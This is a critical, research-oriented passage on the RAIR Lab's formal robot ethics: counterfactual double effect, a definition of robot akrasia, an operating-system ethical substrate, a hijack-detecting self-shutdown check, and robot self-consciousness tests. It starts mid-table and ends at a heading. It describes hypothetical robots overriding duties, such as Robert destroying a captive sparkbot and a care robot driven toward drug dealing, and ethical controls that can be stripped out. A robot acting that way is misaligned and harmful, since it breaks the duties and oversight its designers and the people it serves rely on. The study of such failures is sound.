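| Classical "if φ, then a contradiction" | 0.17 s | 0.09 to 0.34 s |
| Counterfactual "if φ, then a contradiction", which should not be provable | 19.7 s | 1.9 to 120.7 s |

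The counterfactuals took about 15 times as long as the classical conditionals. In the worst case the program has to try every subset of the premises, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets. Each attempt includes a check for consistency, which no algorithm can decide in general, so the program looks for a contradiction until a time limit expires. If it misses one, it treats an inconsistent set as consistent, and any conclusion follows from such a set.

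These tests do not show whether the conditional agrees with human or philosophical judgment. The paper describes its problems as counterfactuals that are true or false "as licensed by our theory", so the expected answers come from the definition being tested. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave a larger set of problems, validated by several human judges, to future work. Even a few judges would probably have objected to the second conclusion about Socrates.

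They also applied the conditional to the two trolley dilemmas, treating a situation as an object that an agent can be in and that makes certain acts available. In the formal C5a, the agent believes it is in situation σ and desires to be in a different one with at least one act that is not forbidden, starts nothing bad and ends nothing good. In C5b, the agent believes that if it were in such a situation, it would not perform the act that double effect requires of it. ShadowProver derived C5a in about 0.8 seconds. It took about 8.4 seconds to derive C5b, about twice the total for all the reported steps for F1 to F4.

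The formulas do not capture reluctance well. An agent beside the trolley track can also hum a tune, which is not forbidden, starts nothing bad and ends nothing good. Because a dilemma can include a harmless act like this, someone who wants to be in a different dilemma satisfies C5a. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the formula "a mere first formulation of a complex mental state".

The derivations do not distinguish reluctant agents from eager ones either. Their premises are axioms about situations and the common knowledge that agents should perform only acts that are not forbidden and that, outside a dilemma, they will perform an act with only positive effects. C5b therefore follows for every agent the axioms cover, including the one who hoped for a runaway trolley. No printed rule produces a desire, so the desire in C5a must come from an axiom, and deriving it confirms only what the designer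 put in. The problem with Socrates also arises here. If the agent's beliefs include the plain prediction that it will throw the switch at the next moment, that prediction alone is a suitable subset, and the definition also yields the opposite of C5b, that the agent would throw the switch even in a harmless situation.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that this work completes their formalization of double effect. It supplies formulas for the missing condition, but the paper does not add them to F1 to F4 or run all the conditions together. Doing so would require two changes. The utility function takes a fluent and a moment in F2 but only a fluent in C5a. C5b refers to the act that complies with double effect, so making it a condition of compliance would be circular. Referring instead to the act that meets C1 to C4 would fix this.

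The lab had planned for such an extension. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes the hierarchy's fourth and highest layer as adding elements of conditional logic to DCEC. But in 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues still left counterfactuals out of their core requirements for a logic of ethics, writing that some ethical theories may need them, although the same paper includes C5 among the conditions of DDE*.

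## Formalizing akrasia in a robot

The doctrine of double effect sorts acts into permissible and impermissible ones, but an agent can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. The Greeks called this failing *akrasia*, usually translated as weakness of will. *Akratic Robots and the Computational Logic Thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) introduces it with a puzzle that Plato analysed. Jones knows that he ought not to drink until he passes out and earnestly desires not to, yet he does so in the company of hard-drinking friends. Thero, a co-author of that paper, recounts in *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024) that Socrates denied that anyone acts against real knowledge, and held that desire can disturb only a belief that falls short of knowledge. Augustine disagreed. He had once helped to steal pears from a neighbour's tree, and he wrote that the wickedness of the theft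 was what made it delightful, so he must have known at the time that it was wrong.

### Eight conditions

Bringsjord and colleagues follow Augustine and hold that robots cannot have real akrasia, because it requires a person with felt experience. But they argue that a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" version, a term they take from Pollock, and that this would be dangerous in war.

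Their example is Robert, a small humanoid robot of the Nao type. Robert has orders to detain any sparkbot, a kind of enemy robot, that it comes across. Sparkbots once knocked Robert over and damaged it, and it now has a standing desire to destroy every sparkbot it can. The obligatory act is to go on holding a captured sparkbot without harming it, and the forbidden act is to destroy it. An act is akratic if and only if:

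1. The agent believes that it ought to perform the obligatory act.
2. It desires to perform the forbidden act.
3. Performing the forbidden act entails not performing the obligatory one.
4. The agent knows this.
5. At the time of the forbidden act, the agent's desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. The agent performs the forbidden act.
7. It does so as a result of its desire.
8. At some later time, it believes that it ought to have performed the obligatory act instead.

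Bringsjord and colleagues call the fifth condition "humbling, pure and simple". In people, a surge of raw emotion usually accompanies the moment of defeat. The researchers despair of capturing that emotion in logic, and "overriding" in their model is purely mechanical.

### The formal version

The formal definition treats a robot as a fixed *substrate*, comparable to an operating system, on which people can install and remove *modules*. The substrate and each module have a knowledge base, which is a set of formulas. A module need not use logic internally and could be a neural network, since first-order theorem proving can simulate any computation and so can describe any module. But a step-by-step description of a network's arithmetic would not contain formulas such as "Robert desires to destroy the sparkbot", which the definition needs. Somebody would still have to extract them. (The criticisms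 and derivations in this section are not the lab's unless a sentence credits it with them.)

Let Γ be all the knowledge bases together, r be Robert, and φ be the circumstance in which the duty applies, namely that Robert has a prisoner. HOLD abbreviates *happens(action(r, hold), t)*, and DESTROY abbreviates *happens(action(r, destroy), t)*. The paper allows the two acts to have different times, but Robert's acts compete for the same moment t. A robot is akratic if and only if one can derive D1 to D6 and D8 from Γ, and D7a and D7b are true of Γ:

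- **D1**: B(r, now, O(r, t, φ, HOLD))
- **D2**: D(r, now, *holds(does(r, destroy), t)*)
- **D3**: DESTROY → ¬HOLD
- **D4**: K(r, now, DESTROY → ¬HOLD)
- **D5**: I(r, t, DESTROY) ∧ ¬I(r, t, HOLD)
- **D6**: DESTROY
- **D7a**: Γ ∪ {D2} ⊢ DESTROY
- **D7b**: Γ − {D2} ⊬ DESTROY
- **D8**: B(r, u, O(r, t, φ, HOLD)), for some moment u no earlier than t

D2 uses the fluent *does(r, destroy)* because in the 2014 grammar an agent can desire only that a fluent hold. An added axiom states that this fluent holds if and only if the act happens.

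D5 formalizes "overrides" as an intention to destroy and the absence of an intention to hold. In the story, Robert's desire for revenge is rated on a scale from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible), but the operator D has no argument for a number. A slight desire would therefore satisfy D5 as well as an irresistible one, provided it produced the intention.

The two halves of D7 are statements about proofs, and are not formulas in the language of DCEC. To test whether an act results from a desire, they require deleting the desire and checking whether the act still follows. The test for "means" in double effect similarly deletes the entities involved in a harm. The D7 test works well for a case that Bringsjord and colleagues mention, in which a soldier with full clearance to kill an enemy happens to get revenge by doing so. The killing follows from the soldier's orders without the desire for revenge,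 so the desire did not cause it.

The deletion works only if the desire is itself a premise. Suppose Γ instead contains a description of the damage to Robert and a rule that a robot with such damage desires to destroy sparkbots. Deleting the desire then changes nothing, because the remaining premises still prove it. D7b then fails, so Robert does not count as akratic, although the story is the same.

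### Robert and the sparkbot

Robert starts out as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, *selfd*. Later its handlers give it the job of managing detainees and install a second module, *deta*. Neither module causes trouble on its own. The lab staged two sequences:

- In the first, Robert captures a sparkbot, proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, and destroys it anyway.
- In the second, the lab's layered system for ethical reasoning controls Robert at the level of the operating system, and Robert does not harm the prisoner.

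Two simple rules, which are illustrative and not the paper's formulas, show how such a conflict can arise. For example, *selfd* might contain the rule that Robert intends to destroy any robot within reach that has damaged it, and *deta* the rule that Robert ought to hold every prisoner unharmed. Both rules would apply to a captured sparkbot that once toppled Robert.

The RAIR Lab used ShadowProver for the demonstration. According to the lab, the robot must be able to detect an instance of akrasia and to reason about an act it has not performed, concluding that it would have acted akratically if it had hurt the prisoner. Because D7 is about proofs, drawing this conclusion requires something outside the logic, as with double effect.

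Before the lab presented this work at a conference in Chicago, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute announced a demonstration with two robots, one that gives in to the temptation to take revenge and one that resists its vengeful "heart". The survey *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, instead describes the choice as one between retaliating against an attack in self-defence and refraining. The difference matters because a robot that defends itself against an attack in progress may be doing nothing wrong, in which case it isn't akratic. In the paper, Robert wants revenge for an attack that is long over.

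Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this one, and judged all five to be proofs of concept far from practical use. That seems right for Robert. The lab supplied the order, the old injury, the desire and the conflict, so the sequences show that a formal definition of akrasia can be connected to a real robot, but not how the robot would handle a conflict nobody planned.

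### Checking modules together

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) propose to remedy this by putting ethical reasoning beneath the modules instead of inside them. Every robot's operating system would include an *ethical substrate* between the sensors and motors below and all higher-level programs above. Every planned action, and ideally every new or updated module, would need the substrate's approval.

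They argue for this with a story set in 2084. A hospital company buys a "deep-empathy" module, COLT, for robots that look after dying patients. One robot's patient has a small daughter who will probably end up on the streets when he dies. The robot comes across an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer provides for his family by making illegal drugs, and COLT instructs the robot to do the same. COLT's makers had no reason to build general moral reasoning into a product for empathy.

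A small formal version has two modules. COLT makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs. GEN gathers information, and finds that the patient needs money and that no legal way of getting any is available. According to the robot's knowledge base, taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money. The robot must have money to give it, and having it requires either selling drugs or some legal activity. Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that each module passes when checked separately, but SNARK, the first-order prover inside ShadowProver, finds a contradiction when given all the information at once.

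The printed example doesn't quite support this, because the robot's knowledge base already contains "take care of needs" as a fact. That fact and GEN's report are enough to prove, without COLT, that the robot acts illegally. GEN passes its separate check only because that check leaves out the designers' prohibition. If the fact is removed from the knowledge base and comes from COLT instead, the example works as intended, because the modules are then harmful only in combination, even when the separate checks include the prohibition.

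When the substrate finds a conflict, it could reject the new module, or it could look for the smallest set of changes that makes the formulas consistent and apply those changes to the modules. The second option would be difficult for a neural network, which has no formula to edit.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare ethical controls above the operating system to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable with instructions from the internet. Terrorists who stole a military robot would likewise remove its high-level ethics. The lab had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, and they acknowledge that their own architecture does not yet meet the requirement. The robot uses its ethical reasoning only when it already believes a situation is ethically charged.

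### When the duty is real

D1 says that Robert believes it has a duty, and none of the eight conditions says that the duty exists. In the story, though, Robert is under orders. Suppose that the duty is real and that at t Robert still believes both that it has the duty and that it has a prisoner. The rules printed in the same paper then lead to a contradiction:

1. K(r, t, I(r, t, HOLD)). By R14, which turns recognized duties into intentions.
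2. I(r, t, HOLD). From 1, by R4.
3. ¬I(r, t, HOLD). From D5.

Giving up R13, which leads from intentions to acts, would not remove the contradiction, because the contradiction arises before Robert acts. R13 also supports the definition by yielding the second half of D5. If Robert intended at t to hold the sparkbot at t, R13 would imply that Robert held it, which D3 and D6 rule out.

If Robert is mistaken and has no such duty, D1 to D8 are free of this contradiction, but then destroying the sparkbot breaks no duty, even though Bringsjord and colleagues call the act forbidden. Dropping R14 would also remove the contradiction, but it would leave no printed rule leading from duties towards action.

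A third escape is to let Robert's belief lapse. D1 covers what Robert believes now and D8 what it believes afterwards, but neither covers what it believes at t, when R14 requires the belief. The 2014 rules for combining beliefs, R11a and R11b, apply only within a single moment, so they do not carry the belief forward. This escape is narrow because R6 applies modus ponens across moments. A robot that also believes the triviality "if I have this duty, I have it" therefore keeps the belief. From 2017, R_B makes all beliefs persist.

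Thero later argued that every akratic act is one of two kinds, and this distinction shows which kind the third option describes. In *Greek akrasia*, desire disrupts the agent's belief at the moment of action, so he comes to think the act acceptable or loses access to his judgement that it is wrong. In *Augustinian akrasia*, he still believes the act is wrong while he does it, but his will fails. D1 to D8 do not distinguish the two because they do not say whether the agent holds this belief at t. Adding the belief at t would produce the Augustinian kind, which Bringsjord and colleagues set out to define, but R14 would then make the description contradictory whenever the duty is real and Robert believes that it has a prisoner. A robot in DCEC can therefore forget a real duty when it acts, but cannot knowingly neglect it.

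Γ may also be inconsistent, in which case it proves every formula, including D1 to D6 and D8. Only D7b can fail, since it requires that something *not* be provable. If deleting the desire restores consistency, D7b can hold too, and if it does, the definition classifies the robot as akratic. This agrees with the paper's explanation that "outwardly akratic-seeming behavior" could result from the unintended consequences of poor engineering. However, the same Γ proves that Robert held the sparkbot unharmed, so it cannot be used to predict what the robot does.

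The contradiction is useful for an ethical substrate because a prover that checks the modules together can report it as a fault. Under the two illustrative rules, *selfd* gives Robert an intention to destroy the sparkbot, and *deta*, by R14, gives it an intention to hold the sparkbot. R13 implies that Robert does both, contrary to D3. Without R14, the two rules would be consistent, so a consistency check would find nothing even though Robert would neglect its duty. Even with R14, the contradiction appears only once Γ includes a prisoner that has damaged Robert. There is no such prisoner when the handlers install *deta*, so they would have to test the modules against possible situations as well as the present one.

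Thero's definitions differ from the 2014 conditions in two other ways. He leaves out regret because he is concerned with what goes wrong up to the moment of action, though he notes that an agent who never regrets the act may have a vice rather than akrasia. In DCEC the regret condition has little effect after 2017, because R_B carries the belief in D1 forward and D8 follows automatically. In Thero's version, the desire for the wrong act also overrides a *desire* to do the right one, whereas in 2014 it overrides a belief. His version fits Jones better, since Jones earnestly desires to stay sober. Robert needs no such desire, so a robot entirely indifferent to its duty could satisfy D1 to D8.

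### Self-control against a hijacker

In 2015 the lab also studied robots that act against their own intentions. In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord ask what people look for when they judge that someone chose freely, leaving aside whether robots have free will. In the psychological research they draw on, people judged an act to be freely chosen when it was intentional, matched the agent's desires and was free of constraints. They add that the agent has to know what it is doing as it does it. One of their cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who was acquitted after he drove across town and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep.

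In their simulation, a virus has infected a robot that has a duty to help injured comrades. Whenever the robot identifies a wounded comrade and forms the intention to help, the virus makes it assault him instead. The simulated robot can either give the man a medical kit or push him over a ledge into lava. Bello and colleagues compare three cases:

| Case | What the robot concludes | What happens |
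|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, no knowledge of ownership | that it intended both to help and to harm | it assaults the man, and its reasoning ends in absurdity |
| Hijacking, with knowledge of ownership | that the assault does not come from its own intention | it shuts itself down |
| No hijacking, with knowledge of ownership | that it caused the helping itself | it heals the man |

The first result comes from the premise that if an agent performs an act and knows its effects, it intended the act. The robot sees itself commit the assault and knows what assault does, so it attributes the intention to itself. The stricter ownership rule requires that the robot formed the intention as its own, perceives itself acting, and knows of no other event that would explain the outcome. The rule uses the same first-person term that separates Jack from "the man in the cabin". The robot monitors its acts and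 turns itself off when one has no matching intention.

Bello and colleagues also give a better rule for getting from intentions to acts, under which an agent performs an act it intends unless its system for producing actions is busy with a different one. (The printed formula has the wrong act in its conclusion, but their explanation is clear.) Their rule is close to the default rule that would repair R13. But they still list R13 among the rules of the calculus, and as long as it applies, an intention to act at once leads to the act whatever else the robot is doing. R14 could have a similar exception, so that a recognized duty produces an intention unless a stronger desire competes. DCEC could then describe Augustinian akrasia without contradiction, but it would need a measure of how strong a desire is.

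The safeguard would not have stopped Robert, since destroying the sparkbot is Robert's own act. Robert forms the intention, perceives itself carrying it out and knows of no other cause, so the act passes the ownership check. Bello and colleagues designed the safeguard to protect a robot from outside control, which is a different problem from temptation. Their evidence is also preliminary, because they assume for simplicity that every agent perceives everything that happens, and they had outlined their proofs but not yet verified them by machine.

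### Whether a rule conflict is akrasia

In their paper on double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define akrasia more loosely, as succumbing to temptation to violate moral principles. Whether Robert does this depends on what counts as temptation. By the lab's account, Robert lacks the felt experience that real akrasia requires, and the conflict comes from two modules that its handlers never checked together. We don't usually call a program weak-willed because its rules conflict, as many programs' rules do.

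There is a case for the name, however. In *Weakness of Will*, Haas (2014) draws on computational modelling and neuroscience to argue that people act against their better judgement because of suboptimal interactions between systems within them. If that is right, a clash between Robert's modules resembles the human failing more than the lab's emphasis on consciousness suggests.

But when people believe an act is wrong, they may struggle against the temptation to do it, and they often resist if the temptation is mild. With the two illustrative rules and no R14, Robert would destroy the sparkbot whether or not it had proved that it shouldn't. The name "akrasia" would fit better if the robot kept to its duty when its desire was at level 1 and gave in at level 5. The lab's story includes these levels of desire, but D1 to D8 do not.

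## Robot tests of self-consciousness

To judge whether it is to blame for something, a robot has to know which acts are its own. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore regard self-consciousness as a requirement for moral competence. In their example, a man threatens to shoot you unless you steal a candy bar for him. He is to blame and you are not, but you can only claim this if you can think of yourself as yourself. Their approach, which they call Psychometric AI, replaces the question of whether robots can be self-conscious with the task of building one that passes a definite test. They chose the mirror test, which psychologists use on animals and infants, and a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. (The derivations and criticisms below are not the lab's unless a sentence credits it with them.)

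### Cogito and the mirror

In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks a subject's face, places the subject in front of a mirror and watches whether it treats the mark as its own. Gordon Gallup tried this with chimpanzees in 1970. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version uses a simulated robot, Cogito, with a red splotch on its forehead.

Let r be the robot and r\* the robot as itself, the first-person term of DCEC\*. (The lab writes I and I\*, but I is also the operator for intending.) Cogito's premises are:

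- **Imitation**: If r knows that it and another agent a did the same thing at t1, and again at t2, then r knows that a is its mirror reflection.
- **Mirror physics**: If r sees a splotch on a, and believes that a is its reflection, then r believes that r\* has a splotch.
- **Wiping**: r knows that if r\* wipes its own forehead, the splotch will go.
- **Planning**: If r intends that a fluent not hold, and knows that some act by r\* would terminate it, then r intends to do that act.
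- **No splotch**: At every moment, r wants to have no splotch and believes that it has none.

Cogito waves left and then right, and the figure in the mirror, m, does the same. The rest is a short chain:

1. K(r, now, *mirror(r, m)*). From the two waves, by Imitation.
2. B(r, now, *mirror(r, m)*). From 1, since agents believe what they know.
3. P(r, now, *holds(splotched(m), now)*). Given: r sees the splotch on m.
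4. B(r, now, *holds(splotched(r\*), now)*). From 2 and 3, by Mirror physics.
5. I(r, now, ¬*holds(splotched(r\*), now)*). From 4 and the desire to have no splotch.
6. I(r, now, *happens(action(r\*, wipe(r\*)), now)*). From 5, by Wiping and Planning.

None of the printed premises yields line 5. Bringsjord and colleagues mention further formulas connecting belief and desire but do not print them, and one of those presumably yields line 5.

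The printed premises also contain two errors. First, those about waving state twice that the robot waves and never that m does, so Imitation could only show that the robot is its own reflection. This is probably just a misprint, because the program's code applies Imitation to a separate agent called "other". Second, No splotch covers every moment, including the one at which Cogito sees the mark. Cogito then believes both that it has a splotch and that it doesn't, and under the 2017 closure rule R_B it would believe everything. Limiting the belief to moments before Cogito looks in the mirror would solve this.

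Mirror physics contains the substance of the test. An animal that passes must somehow work out that the mark it sees on another face is on its own, but Cogito is given this connection as a premise, already stated in terms of r\*. Imitation is also fallible evidence of a reflection. If a person with a red mark copied Cogito's two waves, Cogito would "know" that the person was its reflection and wipe its clean forehead. Since K implies truth, the theory would also imply that the person really was a reflection.

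Other researchers have since studied what a robot needs to pass the mirror test. Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, broke the test down into the components any subject needs to pass, and used these to suggest experiments with infants and animals. Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, used a method closer to the lab's. Their robot talks to itself, reasons about symbols that stand for its sensory signals, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself.

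### Floridi's pill puzzle

Floridi wanted to answer a question asked by the philosopher Fred Dretske, "How do you know you are not a zombie?" A zombie in this sense behaves much like a human but has no conscious experience. Floridi's *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005) proposed a game with four versions of increasing difficulty, the last of which only a self-conscious agent could win.

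The easiest test is an old logic puzzle. A guard has three red fezzes and two blue ones and puts a red fez on each of three prisoners, who can see only the others' hats. He asks each in turn for the colour of his own. A doesn't know, so B and C cannot both be wearing blue. B doesn't know either, but if C were wearing blue, B would have worked out from A's answer that his own fez was red. C concludes that his fez is red. Floridi points out that any machine capable of inference can solve it.

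The next version uses boots, some of which crush the feet, so each prisoner can feel which kind he is wearing. In the third, two of five drinks cause deafness, and a prisoner who hears the guard's question can infer that he did not have one of those two. Floridi thought that zombies could do this but that the computers of his day, and any foreseeable at the time, could not, because they did not understand the question.

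In the fourth version, two of five tablets make a person unable to speak and three do nothing. A prisoner who has taken a harmless tablet cannot feel that it is harmless. When asked which tablet he took, he says that he doesn't know, hears himself say it, and realizes that he must have taken a harmless one. Floridi argues that this requires him to recognize that he is both the person speaking and the person described as ignorant. Floridi intends this argument only for the first prisoner to answer. If all three take harmless tablets and speak in turn, the last could count three voices and infer the answer without any sense of self.

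Bringsjord argued in *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010) that logic-based AI could pass the knowledge-game test in the foreseeable future. His lab built a demonstration in 2015. Two of its three robots get dumbing pills, the third gets a placebo, and a tester asks them which pill they received.

### The proof, step by step

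Let r be the robot with the placebo. The robots learn the rules at t1, take the pills at t2, hear the question at t3, and give a first answer at t4 and a second at t5. Write *dumb(x)* for "x took a dumbing pill at t2" and *spoke(x)* for "x said 'I don't know' at t4". The robots know that a robot cannot speak after taking a dumbing pill, that r took either a dumbing pill or the placebo, and the order of these events. They can also apply modus ponens and modus tollens to what they know.

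The tester's question becomes the formula K(r, t4, ¬*dumb(r)*): at t4, r knows that it did not take a dumbing pill. The prover's first attempt fails, because either pill is compatible with the premises. The robot therefore says "I don't know", and its knowledge base gains a new premise, which is line 1 of the second attempt:

1. K(r, t4, *spoke(r\*)*). Given: r knows that it itself spoke.
2. K(r, t4, *dumb(r\*)* → ¬*spoke(r\*)*). From the common knowledge about dumbing pills.
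3. K(r, t4, ¬*dumb(r\*)*). From 1 and 2, by modus tollens.
4. K(r, t4, ¬*dumb(r)*). The formula to prove.

Line 4 does not follow from line 3 by the printed premises, although Bringsjord and colleagues write that the premises suffice and that one of the lab's provers verified the proof. The robot knows that *it itself* took no dumbing pill, but the question is about a robot called r. Jack, the amnesiac in the cabin, had the opposite problem. He knew a fact about "Jack" but not that it was about him.

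Bringsjord and colleagues present this gap between r\* and r as an advantage of DCEC\*. They report a theorem that, from an agent's first-person belief that it has some attribute, one cannot prove that anything under an ordinary name has that attribute. They follow the philosopher John Perry, who holds that people can have beliefs about themselves even without any bodily sensation. If the theorem holds, the step from line 3 to line 4 requires an extra premise, such as K(r, t4, r\* = r), meaning that the robot knows its own name. The lab's program presumably has an equivalent premise, which is harmless but has to come from the programmers.

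One could instead remove the first person altogether. If line 1 were K(r, t4, *spoke(r)*), line 4 would follow immediately by the same modus tollens. A robot would then pass if it kept a log of which robots had spoken and listed itself by serial number like the rest. A question phrased in terms of r\* would fit Floridi's purpose better, because that log alone would not answer it.

The proof's timing is also odd. Line 4 concerns t4, so the proof shows that the robot already knew the answer when it said "I don't know". Bringsjord and colleagues call that message "straightforward and honest", and it is, if we consider only what the program had worked out by then. But agents in the logic immediately know the consequences of their knowledge, so by that standard the robot's statement was false. Asking what the robot knows at t5 would remove the conflict.

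The proof never uses the number of pills or the presence of the other robots, so one robot with one unknown pill would reason in the same way. The fez puzzle requires more reasoning because it depends on both the counts and the prisoners' knowledge of each other. The pill puzzle is harder only in that Floridi thought zombies could not pass it. The proof doesn't reflect even that difference. Floridi thought zombies could pass the test with drinks that cause deafness, but a proof for that test would have exactly the same form, with "heard the question" in place of "spoke".

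### In the simulator and on real robots

The lab first staged the puzzle in PAGI World, its two-dimensional simulator with realistic physics, where an outside program controls a character and can send text to the screen. The dumbing pills are red, but the robots cannot detect the colour. A person drags a pill onto each robot and then types the question as a DCEC\* formula. The prover fails, and the robot jumps to show that it has a message, "I don't know". The program then gives the robot line 1.

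To arrive at line 1 by itself, the robot would have to speak, hear the sound, recognize that it was the speaker, and store this in a form it could reason with. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that line 1 stands in for this whole perceptual process, which they did not model. Their prover did not handle the perception operator. But recognizing oneself as the speaker is the ability that Floridi's game was meant to test.

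Line 1 doesn't restart the prover, so the person has to type the same question again, and the second attempt succeeds. Floridi's prisoner, by contrast, corrects himself without being asked again.

| | Simulator | Nao robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | a person drops them on the characters | taps on sensors in the head |
| Effect of a dumbing pill | the rules state it | muting, without the robot's knowledge |
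| Question | a typed formula | "Which pill did you receive?" |
| Record that the robot spoke | supplied by the program | added after the robot hears itself |
| Second attempt | the person repeats the question | automatic |

The physical version, with three small humanoid Nao robots, removed some of this help. A language system translated the spoken question into the formula, using two assumptions written for this test: a robot that receives a pill ingests it, and the questioner wants to know what the robot knows when it answers. All three robots tried to prove the formula, failed and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It then tried the proof again, said "Sorry, I know now!" and added that it had proved that its pill was not a dumbing one.

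It is less clear how the robot established that the voice was its own. TechRadar's *Uh-oh, a robot just passed the self-awareness test* said the robot distinguished its voice from another robot's, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues write only that it "is able to hear itself speak". Three robots of the same model may well sound alike. If each had only listened for the words "I don't know", the two muted robots would have heard them too and wrongly concluded that they had spoken. So the program must have had some way of linking the sound to the right robot, possibly just a record that its own speech command had succeeded, which would not involve recognizing a voice.

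### Two soldiers and one health pack

The RAIR Lab also used PAGI World to present a robot with a dilemma. The robot must give health packs to injured soldiers, but it finds two of them and has only one pack. The lab designed the scene in response to an experiment by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, in which a minimally ethical robot had to choose which of two people to save, dithered, and let both die. The lab's robot recognizes the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If the solution satisfies its obligations well enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose.

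This policy is sensible, but the printed rules of DCEC do not produce it. If the robot recognizes both duties, R14 and the October 2017 form of R13 imply that it hands its only pack to each soldier, a contradiction like the one over the cup that the home agent could not move. A program could treat such a contradiction as the sign of a dilemma and switch to another procedure for choosing, but that procedure would be outside the logic. So would the judgement that half a pack is "sufficient", since the operator O does not allow a duty to be partly fulfilled. The designer would also need to limit how long the robot searches for creative solutions while two people are bleeding.

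On a real robot, the lab planned to reserve DCEC for hard cases. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* reprints the design, which connects to DIARC, the robot control system of Scheutz's group. Information passes upwards through up to four layers:

1. Fast, shallow processing modelled on UIMA, the framework behind IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, decides whether a situation needs ethical deliberation at all.
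2. Reasoning by analogy looks for an earlier decision in a similar situation.
3. If the analogy yields no confident conclusion, a prover for DCEC\* takes over.
4. The last layer adds conditional logic, for counterfactuals such as what would have happened if the robot had been more empathetic.

The design saves time, and many situations do not need a proof. But if a lower layer reaches a wrong answer with high confidence, the case never reaches the prover. Suppose the robot has several times correctly given a whole pack to the first wounded soldier it met. When it meets two, the analogy may seem close enough that it gives the whole pack to the first one, without considering half a pack each. The guarantee that Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello claimed for proofs in 2006 would then cover only the cases that the lower layers pass on.

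### Bringsjord's disclaimer

In the "Disclaimer" section of the paper on the Nao robots, Bringsjord denies that any of the machines is self-conscious. He holds that a mere machine cannot have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, and that true self-consciousness requires it. He thinks one can still specify the logical structure of self-consciousness and build machines that process it well enough to pass tests. He calls all such machines "zombies". The paper adds that some of his co-authors may disagree, but that this doesn't affect the engineering.

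This position is hard to reconcile with the choice of test. Floridi designed the fourth version so that zombies would lose it. If the Nao robot is a zombie and won, the game does not detect self-consciousness and Floridi's argument fails. If the game does, either the robot is self-conscious or it did not really win. Bringsjord and colleagues write that passing confirms "structural aspects" of self-consciousness, which is a weaker claim than Floridi's.

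Floridi had anticipated a reason to doubt such a win. Discussing the deafening drinks, he wrote that programmers could build particular answers into a machine, but he called this an "ad hoc and brittle trick" and distinguished winning one instance of a game from winning games of that type. He also noted that the tablets could just as well paralyse the arms, with the players answering by raising them. That variant would be a good check on the lab's robots. As described, they have a premise about pills and speech and a way of recording speech, so they would first need a new premise about arms and a way of recording arm movements.

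### Press coverage and criticism

The demonstration took place on 9 July 2015, according to Business Insider (2015), and reports spread within days. Much of the coverage claimed more than the paper did. The Robot Report described the moment the robot hears its voice as "when it becomes self-aware". CNN (2015) wrote that this level of self-awareness had been unheard of until then, although by the lab's own standards Cogito had already passed a test of self-consciousness. Hooton (2015), in *A robot has passed a self-awareness test*, reported that two of the robots were told they had received a dumbing pill, but telling them would have given them the answer. He added that the roboticists knew such a simple test amounted to little, and quoted the philosopher John Sullins, who thought they were "barking up the right tree".

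Gizmodo's *This Robot Just Passed a Rudimentary Self-awareness Test* was more sceptical, pointing out that passing a test of self-awareness does not measure self-awareness, and that people overestimate the intelligence of cute machines.

The sharpest criticism came from *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), by REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems at Utrecht University. It called the news reports a "gross exaggeration" and argued that the robots needed only some well-known patterns of reasoning and a rudimentary form of self-observation, remembering what they had said. Self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but it is not sufficient, and this form of it hardly seems relevant. The proof supports this, since the only thing the robot learns between the two attempts is that it spoke. Bringsjord would accept that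 the robots are not conscious, so the remaining disagreement is about how much the logical structure matters. He told Vice that the lab was making progress on "a logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness".

In the same interview, he said that the Nao robots sometimes failed for reasons nobody could explain, even when their code had been verified "top to bottom". He also warned, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*, against robots that learn in mysterious ways and become black boxes. His warning about learning systems is reasonable, but his experience with the Naos shows that a proof about a robot's reasoning does not cover its motors, microphones and speakers.

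### Tests since 2015

No other group appears to have published a repetition of the pill puzzle on any system. More recent studies of self-awareness use different tests and concern language models. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) introduces functional definitions of self-consciousness and a dataset based on them, assesses ten leading models, and looks for corresponding representations inside the models. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses strategic games in which the best move depends on how well one expects others to reason. If a model changes its expectations when told that its opponents are "like you", the study treats this as a sign of self-awareness.

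Floridi's game tests whether a system can learn something about its own state by noticing that it has just acted, and neither approach tests this. Giving a language model the original puzzle in words would show little, because the puzzle and its solution have been online for years. A better version would disable one of the model's means of acting, such as a tool for sending messages, without telling the model, which would then have to try the tool to learn whether it still worked.

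## Degrees of belief and conflicting arguments

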